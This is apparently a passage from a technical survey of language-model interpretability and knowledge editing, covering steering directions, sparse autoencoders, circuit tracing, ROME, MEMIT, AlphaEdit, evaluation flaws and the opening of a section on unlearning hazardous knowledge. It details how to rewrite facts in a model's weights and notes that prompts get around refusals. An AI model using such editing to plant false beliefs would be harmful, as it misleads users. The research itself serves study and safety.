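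It is less clear why directions appear. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language, that learning to predict the next word produces directions. Lee and colleagues object that such proofs cover only a model's last layer, whereas experimenters usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. How often texts mention two things together may also matter. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, but not between companies and their chief executives.

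Steering one concept leaves another alone only if their directions are perpendicular, and whether they are depends on how one measures angles. Bau describes a measure that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here a and b are two directions, and Cov(γ) describes how the vectors the model uses to score words vary together. By this measure, concepts that can change independently, such as male versus female and English versus French, should be perpendicular. However, Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts than it seemed.

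Some concepts don't lie along one direction. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and place the numbers they add along a spiral. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday point in different directions. Adding the first step to Thursday's position gives a point outside the circle that is still closer to Thursday than to any other day. To turn Thursday into Friday, an editor would have to rotate the pattern. These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, but the days are still easy to locate because a circle takes up only two of a layer's thousands of dimensions.

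### Splitting activations into features

Comparing averages works only for concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds candidate features without being told what to look for. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises, over many texts,

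‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes the total activation of the features, so that only a few are active for any one text, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Each column of W_d has length 1 and is the direction of one feature. In 2024 researchers at the AI company Anthropic used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's answers began to focus on the bridge.

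Critics object that the list of features depends on how many the researcher allows. A small autoencoder might have one feature for French cities, while a larger one might have separate features for Paris as a place to visit and Paris as a seat of government. The penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose that "city" and "Paris" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that a text about Paris activates both fully. With one feature for each concept, the activations add up to 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. Training may therefore produce a "Paris" feature that already includes being a city, and a "city" feature that is inactive for Paris. The model would then still treat Paris as a city after someone deleted the "city" feature.

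There may therefore be no single correct list of a model's features, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants a full inventory of what a model represents. It matters less to someone interested in one concept, because they can test a candidate direction by changing the activations along it and seeing what the model does.

### Steering 17 models

Wu and colleagues, whose audit of 17 models also tested the removal of Chinese and English, ran this test on 24 concepts, including cities, people, animals and abstractions such as freedom. For each concept they averaged the activations for a few sentences in English and Chinese, some of which described the concept without naming it, and subtracted the average for ten neutral sentences. They then added the resulting direction d to the residual stream h:

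h′ = h + c‖h‖ · d/‖d‖

The strength c is a fraction of the stream's length, ‖h‖, so the same c gives a push of the same relative size in every model.

Each concept had a partner, such as Tokyo for Paris. The researchers gave the model neutral prompts and measured how much steering raised the probability of words such as "Paris" and "Eiffel" relative to words related to Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction raised this relative probability, its partner's direction lowered it, and random directions did not raise it. To avoid tuning the settings to the concepts being tested, they chose the layer and strength using three-quarters of the concepts and tested the remaining quarter, rotating until they had tested them all.

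This table gives the share of concepts that passed in five Qwen3 models of different sizes. The first row comes from an earlier test of eight concepts, with the layer and strength chosen by hand.

| Billions of weights | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen by hand | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Settings chosen on other concepts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

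With a cruder method, steering had seemed to grow steadily stronger as models got larger. That method added the raw difference between the averages, multiplied by the same number in every model, at a fixed layer, and measured only the first token of the target word. But the raw difference ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the residual stream, with no clear relation to model size, so some models were steered much harder than others. The trend disappeared after correcting any one of the units, the measure, or the choice of layer and strength. In the final analysis, the effect rose by 0.31 with each doubling in size, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.73, so there was no clear trend, though a moderate one can't be ruled out.

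When a Llama model wrote a short story with the Paris direction at a strength of 0.2, a woman drinking her morning coffee looked out at a "charming Parisian street" instead of a garden. At 0.35, the model mostly repeated "Parisian".

Wu and colleagues also clamped the single neuron most selective for a concept, holding its activation at a chosen value. The model's output got worse and the concept did not appear. Such neurons were also less selective on new sentences, where the gap between their responses to the concept and to other things fell from about 6 standard deviations to about 2. A few well-chosen neurons might have worked better than one, but we would expect this contrast with the direction if the concept is spread over many units.

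The audit counted words associated with the concept, and steering worked best about four-fifths of the way through the model, close to the output. A direction could therefore pass by making the model say "Paris" more often, without affecting anything the model works out from the idea of Paris. A better test is to change a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

### From Dallas to Austin

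*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method replaces the units in the model's MLP layers with 30 million features, which training keeps sparse much as in a sparse autoencoder. It then maps which features affect which others as the model produces an answer.

Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. The map described the replacement model and might not be true of the original, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently used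 the concept of Texas to answer "Austin", even though the prompt didn't mention Texas.

"Texas" in this map was a group of features that the researchers assembled by hand. Related features recur in different layers, so if an editor changes only one, others may still represent the concept. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. An edit made in English might therefore also affect French and Chinese.

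Circuit tracing gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. The cases they describe are successes, and even in these, the tracing captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens. It finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary by measuring how a small change in a middle layer affects what the model is likely to say, then or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

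J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

J_ℓ measures how a small change in layer ℓ at position t changes the final residual stream at position t′, averaged over a thousand texts and over positions where t′ is no earlier than t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one direction per token. Averaging matters because a change that makes the model output "spider" in one text may not represent spiders in general.

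When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the amounts of the activations that lay along the spider and ant directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in two larger models.

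One swap can also change several answers. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent the model gave. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens, especially number words. In another test, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small". Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" made it answer with the Chinese word for "long".

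Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a concept's direction matters. For 90 two-step questions, they computed a direction for the hidden concept from averages, much as Wu and colleagues had done, and split it into a part made up of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, yet swapping it alone changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers stopped it from affecting the concept's lens directions. This kind of reasoning may therefore not use most of a direction computed from averages.

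Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues note, in an *External commentary* that Anthropic invited, that these directions run through the same units as the rest of the model's activity rather than through units of their own. Dehaene and Naccache contrast this with their theory of the brain, in which certain neurons with long-distance connections share information between areas.

In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports replicating the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda suggests that a concept has a consistent direction when many circuits produce and use it, because they all need a common format. A concept that only one circuit passes to another could have a direction specific to those two circuits, which the lens would miss. The lens also has no single direction for a concept whose name takes several tokens. Nanda expects the lens to give many false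 positives.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Activations from real text fill only part of the space of possible activations, but the lens also depends on how the model would respond to changes that lead outside that part. Two models could therefore behave identically on all real text and still have different lenses. The successful swaps answer this objection only partly. They show that many lens directions affect the answers of the models tested, but a swap may itself produce activations that no real text would.

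### Readable but unused

Even if researchers can read a concept from a direction in a model's activations, the model may not use that direction. Wu and colleagues could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name in all 17 models, with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68. They did not change those activations, so the result doesn't show whether the models use this location information.

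Gurnee and colleagues found that the same direction can matter for one task and not for another. They gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for Spanish and French. The model answered French when asked what language the passage was in, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that kept it writing in Spanish must have been elsewhere or in another form. Someone who tested the edit with only the first two questions would wrongly conclude that it had replaced Spanish everywhere.

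Researchers can also miss concepts by looking only for directions. *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) runs one token's vector from a middle layer through the remaining layers without input from other tokens. In one model that processes images, this put the right concept among the top ten words 55 per cent of the time, averaged over layers and tasks, compared with 25 per cent for an earlier method. However, the remaining layers may compute a concept that was only implicit in the vector, so a more powerful readout makes it harder to conclude that the concept was already there.

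### Steering leaves the weights alone

All of these interventions change activations but leave the model's weights, and everything it has learned, unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to repeat them every time the model runs, and without them the model behaves as it did before.

The swap of France for China depends on this. The model names Beijing as the capital because its weights still connect China with Beijing, just as they still connect France with Paris. The swap changes which country the model is processing and leaves the stored facts about both countries unchanged.

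An engineer could make steering permanent by adding a direction to the biases of one layer, which would shift that layer's activations by the same amount on every text. If the direction represented Paris, the model might keep mentioning Paris, but it would still place Paris in France.

Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain how a model recalls a fact. When the model reaches "Jordan", it combines the two names, and its MLP layers add much of its stored information about him to the residual stream, including basketball and Chicago. This happens before the rest of the sentence shows which fact is needed. The model probably uses the same basketball direction for other players, so suppressing that direction could affect what it says about all of them. To make the model represent Jordan as having played only baseball, an editor has to change the weights that add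 "basketball" in response to his name.

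## Rewriting facts in a trained model

To edit a fact in a model's weights, researchers usually treat it as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its city and Seattle. An edit replaces the object. Since 2022, researchers have been able to edit a single fact with one formula. It has been much harder to get the consequences of an edit right, or to make thousands of edits to one model.

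### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that looks for the place where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves all the activations.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The model now usually gets the city wrong.
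3. The experimenter adds the same noise but restores the saved activations at one token and one layer, then lets the model carry on.

The effect of that token and layer is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer recovered up to 8.7 of those points. Late layers had a large effect at the end of the text, as expected so close to the prediction. More surprisingly, middle layers also had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed its name, and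 that attention heads later carry this information to the end of the text.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Tracing concerns activations, so Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing weights. An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first produces the activations of the layer's units, and the second, W, turns those activations into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. They treated W as a lookup table. The units' activations at the end of the subject's name are the key, k, and the output Wk is the value. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), gives one key a new value:

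W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here k\* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the name. To find the new value, v\*, a program holds the weights fixed and adjusts the layer's output until the model gives the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is a". The difference v\* − Wk\* is the change needed in the layer's output for k\*. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a large sample of Wikipedia text, so it records how strongly the units respond in ordinary use and which of them respond together.

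For the key k\*, the new matrix gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

An edit therefore affects other subjects in proportion to how far their keys overlap with k\*, but C⁻¹ gives less weight to overlap in directions that ordinary text uses heavily. This reduces the edit's effect on common patterns but increases its effect on rare ones. Suppose a layer has two units and one output, k\* is (1, 1), and the output has to rise by 1. Without C, both weights rise by 0.5. With C, if unit 1's average squared activation in ordinary text is nine times unit 2's and the two are almost never active together, the weights rise by 0.1 and 0.9. The output for a subject that activates only unit 1 then rises by 0.1 instead of 0.5, but the output for one that activates only unit 2 rises by 0.9.

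### Pierre Curie, physician

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with rephrasings and similar subjects that an edit should not affect. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in almost all cases, and for 96.4 per cent of rephrasings. For similar subjects, the true answer was more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, the share was 40.4 per cent.

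One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. When the edited model continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with", it named "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. In another text it credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which is impossible because the first vaccine is older than Curie. The edit included neither claim. The model filled in details to suit the new profession, much as Dennett's Tom might have invented a job for his brother. The edit didn't affect how the model described another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after.

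The edit also works in only one direction. Its key comes from Curie's name, and a text that asks for a famous physician doesn't produce that key. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, a sequel by members of the same group, gives an example in which an editor has to change "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" separately.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit by averaging their tracing results over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already knew. Many seemed to be outside the layers that editors normally change. The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

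(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. They scaled the tracing effect in a similar way, from 0 if restoring a layer and its neighbours did nothing to 1 if it fully recovered the true answer.

At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also measured how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

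| Predictor of success | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer the researchers tried except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7 per cent probably reflects failure at that layer. But the result also held when they scored rephrasings and similar subjects, and when they used GPT-2 XL or a second set of facts.

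Perhaps the two procedures simply had different goals, since tracing recovers a true answer and editing inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit to close the gap:

| Edit | Goal |
|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer that the model gave when the subject was noisy |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less probable |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more probable |
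| Fact forcing | Make the true answer probable even when the subject is noisy |

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" tests whether causal tracing, which estimates where a model stores a fact, helps predict how well an edit to a given layer will work. It tries each type of edit with ROME, with its successor MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of one layer or five. After accounting for which layer was edited, tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in edit success. It helped most with fact forcing, a type of edit that copies the set-up of tracing and has little practical use.

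The explanation in "Does Localization Inform Editing?" is that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. The paper sums this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." It also acknowledges that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so layers can't be fully interchangeable. Still, tracing can be right about where information appears in the activations without showing where to intervene. Tracing did identify the right token, since ROME works best at the end of the subject's name.

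Later work supports the idea that an edit's success depends on the choice of layer rather than on where the individual fact is located. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models and compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best overall. On one set of questions in GPT-2 XL, editing at the single layer succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the best layer per fact. On a harder set, the figures were 82.6 and 89.0 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for the layer picked by tracing. The best layer differed between models.

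Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues estimate the best one from gradients, which measure how small changes to each layer's weights would affect the old and new answers. They average the gradients over a sample of facts, without making any edits, and the layer they pick usually works better than the one picked by tracing. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, it seems more likely that such layers are just good places to make edits, though Datta and colleagues suggest that they reveal how models organise knowledge.

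### Consequences that fail to follow

Editing one fact should change some others, but there is often no right answer about which ones or how, because a false fact could have come about in many ways. If Pierre Curie had been a physician, it is unclear whether he would still have won the Nobel Prize in Physics, or what he and Marie Curie would have worked on together. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) ask similar questions about an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 basketball award to Reggie Miller, such as whether the model should now place Miller on Jordan's team.

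When a fact really changes, it is usually clear which other facts change with it. If a country has a new president, for instance, the answer to "Who is the president's spouse?" normally changes too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of such follow-up questions, and the leading editing methods often failed it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

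The way ROME finds v\* may be part of the reason. It searches for any vector that makes the model output the new answer, and that vector need not represent the new concept in the form that later layers use. Replacing Texas with California in a model's activations changed the capital it named because the model already had California features that later layers could use. A ROME edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris might make the model output "Paris" without also making it place the Space Needle in France.

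*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that edits carried over better to related facts whose gradients resembled those of the edited fact. Similar gradients mean that learning either fact would change the same weights in similar ways. Whether an edit carries over therefore depends partly on how much the two facts overlap in storage, and a logical connection between them doesn't guarantee that overlap. Getting edits to carry over to their consequences remains an open problem, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to solve it.

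### Similar concepts that shift

Edits also change things they should leave alone. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes this mainly to correlations between concepts in a model's activations. Nishi and colleagues showed the effect in a small transformer. They arranged 2,048 numbered items in three different circular orders and trained the model on made-up facts about them, such as which item is two places clockwise from another. After training, the activations for the items formed rings.

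The researchers then used ROME to change one item's neighbour. The model learned the new fact, but the ring became distorted, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and drawing inferences from them. Moving an item further around the ring did more damage. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. They saw something similar when they edited the order of the days of the week in Llama and Mamba, two families of full-sized language models.

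Part of the damage may occur because the edit contradicts the model's other facts. If Thursday follows Tuesday and every other fact about the week stays the same, no circle of seven days fits all the facts. A model that relied on the circle would have to distort it, however it stored the days. But Nishi and colleagues also saw distortion when they corrected facts that their small model had learned wrongly, even though those edits made the facts more consistent.

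A study of medical models shows how far the damage can spread. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026), in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, assembled 16,276 questions about medical images from public datasets and tested several ways to correct wrong answers. LoRA trains a small set of added weights that affect every input. BalancEdit keeps each correction separate and uses it only when a new input is close enough to a stored example. These are the results for one model, LLaVA-Med, after a series of edits:

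| | LoRA | BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the corrected answer | 96% | 60% |
| Corrects the same error on similar images | 95% | 63% |
| Keeps right answers to other questions about the same image | 3% | 71% |

When researchers edited only another model's answers about brains and lungs, LoRA also shifted the model's activations for hearts and abdomens. BalancEdit shifted almost no activations beyond those for the edited topics.

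Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to crowding among activations. In the models they examined, the cosine between the activations for two randomly chosen images and questions averaged about 0.8, an angle of roughly 37 degrees. A single training step on one input changes a layer's output for another input in proportion to their overlap. If the inputs are equally strong and their overlap is 0.8, the second output changes by 80 per cent as much as the first. High cosines don't prove that the concepts themselves are hard to tell apart, because a large component common to all inputs would also produce them. ROME's matrix C reduces the effect of such a component, but ordinary LoRA training has no equivalent.

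### Thousands of edits

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can make about a hundred times as many edits as earlier methods and spreads each change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME insists on an exact match to the new value, whereas MEMIT accepts the best compromise between the new values and the old ones. For edits in several rounds, its change to W is

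Δ = RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts in the current round, and R holds the differences between their desired and present values. Kₚ holds the keys from earlier rounds. K₀ holds keys for facts to preserve, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia, so K₀K₀ᵀ serves the same purpose as ROME's C.

These protections weakened as edits to GPT-J accumulated. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that ROME and MEMIT increasingly changed facts about similar subjects. Both methods also erased earlier edits, and ROME erased almost three times as many as MEMIT.

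Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule out the damage mathematically. They split the space of possible keys into perpendicular directions and keep only those that the keys in K₀ hardly use. If the columns of Û are these directions, the matrix P = ÛÛᵀ removes everything else from a change to the weights. When the preserved keys make no use of the remaining directions at all, PK₀ = 0, and so

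(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output for every preserved key then stays the same. Fang and colleagues compared the methods on CounterFact after 2,000 edits to Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights:

| | New answer more probable | Same, for rephrasings | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
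| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit was clearly the best of these, yet the score in the last column still fell by more than 20 points. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, as the exact edit of the four-weight network protected only the patterns the editor had listed. The guarantee is also approximate, because real keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, and AlphaEdit treats very small components as zero.

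Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these editing scores and extended the tests beyond the original 3,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, the new answer was the more probable of the two answers only about half the time in all four models they tested, no better than chance. After 10,000, Llama 3's score on a broad test of knowledge had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1, and the model had become worse at telling which requests to refuse. GPT-J's success rate fell to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits but returned to 98 per cent at 10,000, which may be an error in the evaluation.

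AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, after only 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 rescales each MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which breaks the method's assumption that a change to the layer's output reaches the stream unaltered. But the method worked very well on Qwen2.5. An editing method's success can therefore depend on design details unrelated to where a model stores its facts.

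### Letting the model finish its answer

Most of these success rates come from comparing probabilities, which is an easier test than having the model answer a question. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, used six methods to correct answers that models had got wrong, and asked the questions again. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The edited Llama 2 models answered correctly 38.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with about 96 per cent on the usual tests. A restricted form of fine-tuning scored 61 per cent and ROME 59 per cent, while GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, scored 1 per cent.

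Two flaws in the older tests explain more of the fall than harder questions, which explain little of it. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of an answer before checking each new one. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the tester supplies "Horacio" and then counts "Coppola" as correct, even if the model would have started with another name. The other is cutting off the answer at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model would have said next. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". For ROME in Llama 3, letting the model generate until it stopped on its own lowered the success rate from 78 to 56 per cent.

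Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model. Scores fell to an average of 9.3 per cent for all the methods except the restricted fine-tuning, which reached 40.5 per cent but badly disrupted answers to unrelated questions.

AlphaEdit was not among the six methods, so it may do better. But Suresh and Hariharan found that models often wrote incoherent text after AlphaEdit edits, even when the probabilities looked excellent. They could not tell whether the edits or a fault in the published software caused this.

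### Measuring what an edit leaves alone

Edit locality is the extent to which an edit leaves other knowledge unchanged. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measures of locality are flawed.

One common test checks whether an edited model correctly answers questions unrelated to the edit. But the model may not have known those answers before the edit. Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from a popular test, and it knew the expected answer to only about a third. Even for those, it gave the expected wording only 0.5 per cent of the time, because a model may write "MIT" where the test expects "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Teacher forcing, which supplies the earlier tokens of the expected answer as the model predicts each next token, inflates the score instead. After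 "Massachusetts", a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. With teacher forcing, the model got 37.6 per cent of the tokens right even on questions whose answers it did not know.

The figures above for similar subjects come from CounterFact's measure, which compares the probabilities of only two answers. If an edit changes one person's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT, the test checks whether the model still gives Illinois a higher probability than MIT for a colleague. A model that now named Harvard as the colleague's employer would pass, as long as it ranked Illinois above MIT.

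Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself before and after the edit. The simplest version is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the next token:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / p′ᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i before the edit and p′ᵢ is its probability afterwards. D is zero if the probabilities are unchanged and grows as they move apart, whether or not the original answer was right. When Liu and colleagues strengthened the part of an editing method that protects other knowledge, measures of this kind detected the improvement much more reliably than older ones.

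The older scores can even go up after editing. In the replication of AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5's score on unrelated questions rose from 37 to 46 per cent after 2,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such scores count answers that became right as well as those that stayed right. An increase is therefore evidence that the edits changed something, although the test is supposed to measure how little they changed.

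### Facts in a separate memory

An editor can avoid much of this damage by keeping new facts out of the shared weights, but deciding when to use those facts is then difficult. GRACE left unrelated answers untouched through 1,000 edits, but it gave the corrected answer only about 2 per cent of the time when Yang and colleagues asked questions in the normal way. In the medical study, BalancEdit could identify a single brain lesion after an edit but missed it when the image contained a second lesion. Another correction taught a model to report a lung abnormality on a patient's scan, and the model also reported it on the same patient's healthy scan three months later.

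Cai and colleagues work with a newer kind of model with a built-in memory, which stores a vector for each of many short token sequences and looks it up whenever that sequence occurs. Disabling this memory in one such design, DeepSeek's Engram, hurt factual recall much more than the ability to use information in the prompt. Factual recall therefore seems to depend on the memory more than other abilities do, which makes the memory a promising place to edit facts.

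To change Alex's employer, EngramEdit changes the vectors for sequences that end with the name, such as "of Alex", and leaves the rest of the model as it was. A different wording may look up different sequences, so the method first has the model rephrase the fact several ways. Some sequences also occur in many unrelated texts. The method finds the changes that minimise

‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The matrix A records which wordings use which stored vectors, the rows uⱼ of U are the changes to those vectors, and B holds the total change required for each wording. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common sequences, so it limits changes to frequently used vectors, much as C does in ROME.

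After 2,000 CounterFact edits to the model LongCat-Flash-Lite, EngramEdit scored 99.5 per cent on the edited statements and 97.0 per cent on new rephrasings. The score on statements about similar subjects fell only from 86.8 to 85.2 per cent. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96 per cent of its average score on six general tests. These results are much better than AlphaEdit's, but AlphaEdit was tested on older models, and the CounterFact scores have the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues describe.

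With EngramEdit, edits also carried over to some of the facts that depend on them. On questions that require combining several facts, EngramEdit was nearly three times as accurate as the best rival when the model wrote out its reasoning, but no better than fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately. When the model writes out its reasoning, it names the intermediate subjects, and each name triggers a lookup of its edited vectors. The carryover therefore seems to depend on the model spelling out the steps.

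Facts in this memory can still interfere with one another because different texts contain the same short sequences. More than 92 per cent of the new errors on unrelated questions involved looking up a vector that an edit had changed.

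## Removing knowledge after training or by design

Model editing replaces one fact with another, but sometimes a developer wants a model to lose knowledge altogether, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Training the model to refuse questions about viruses leaves the knowledge in its weights, and people keep finding prompts that get around refusals. Leaving texts about viruses out of the training data works better, but a developer who has already trained the model would have to start again. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to remove some knowledge or ability, would be much cheaper if it worked.

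### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, a forget set about the unwanted subject and a retain set about other things. The simplest method, gradient difference, changes the weights to minimise

−L_forget + α L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors on the forget and retain sets, and α sets the weight of L_retain. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse on the forget set. MaxEnt instead trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in texts from the forget set. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on activations instead of outputs. It pushes the activations of certain layers in a random direction for texts in the forget set, and keeps those layers' activations close to their original values for other texts.

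After any of these methods, the model answers questions about the subject badly. The information may have been deleted from the weights, or it may still be there but suppressed, meaning that some other change keeps it from reaching the output. Asking more questions can't distinguish deletion from suppression, so researchers retrain the model briefly and check whether it regains the knowledge faster than a model that never had it could learn it.

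### Retraining on half the secret

Retraining a model on the forgotten facts is a flawed test of whether unlearning removed them, because it may teach them again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this by dividing the facts into two groups, retraining on one and testing on the other. They chose facts that could not be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.

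They also defined complete removal. Let θ be the model's weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and Y the true answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been different, the unlearned weights would then have been the same, apart from chance variation in training.

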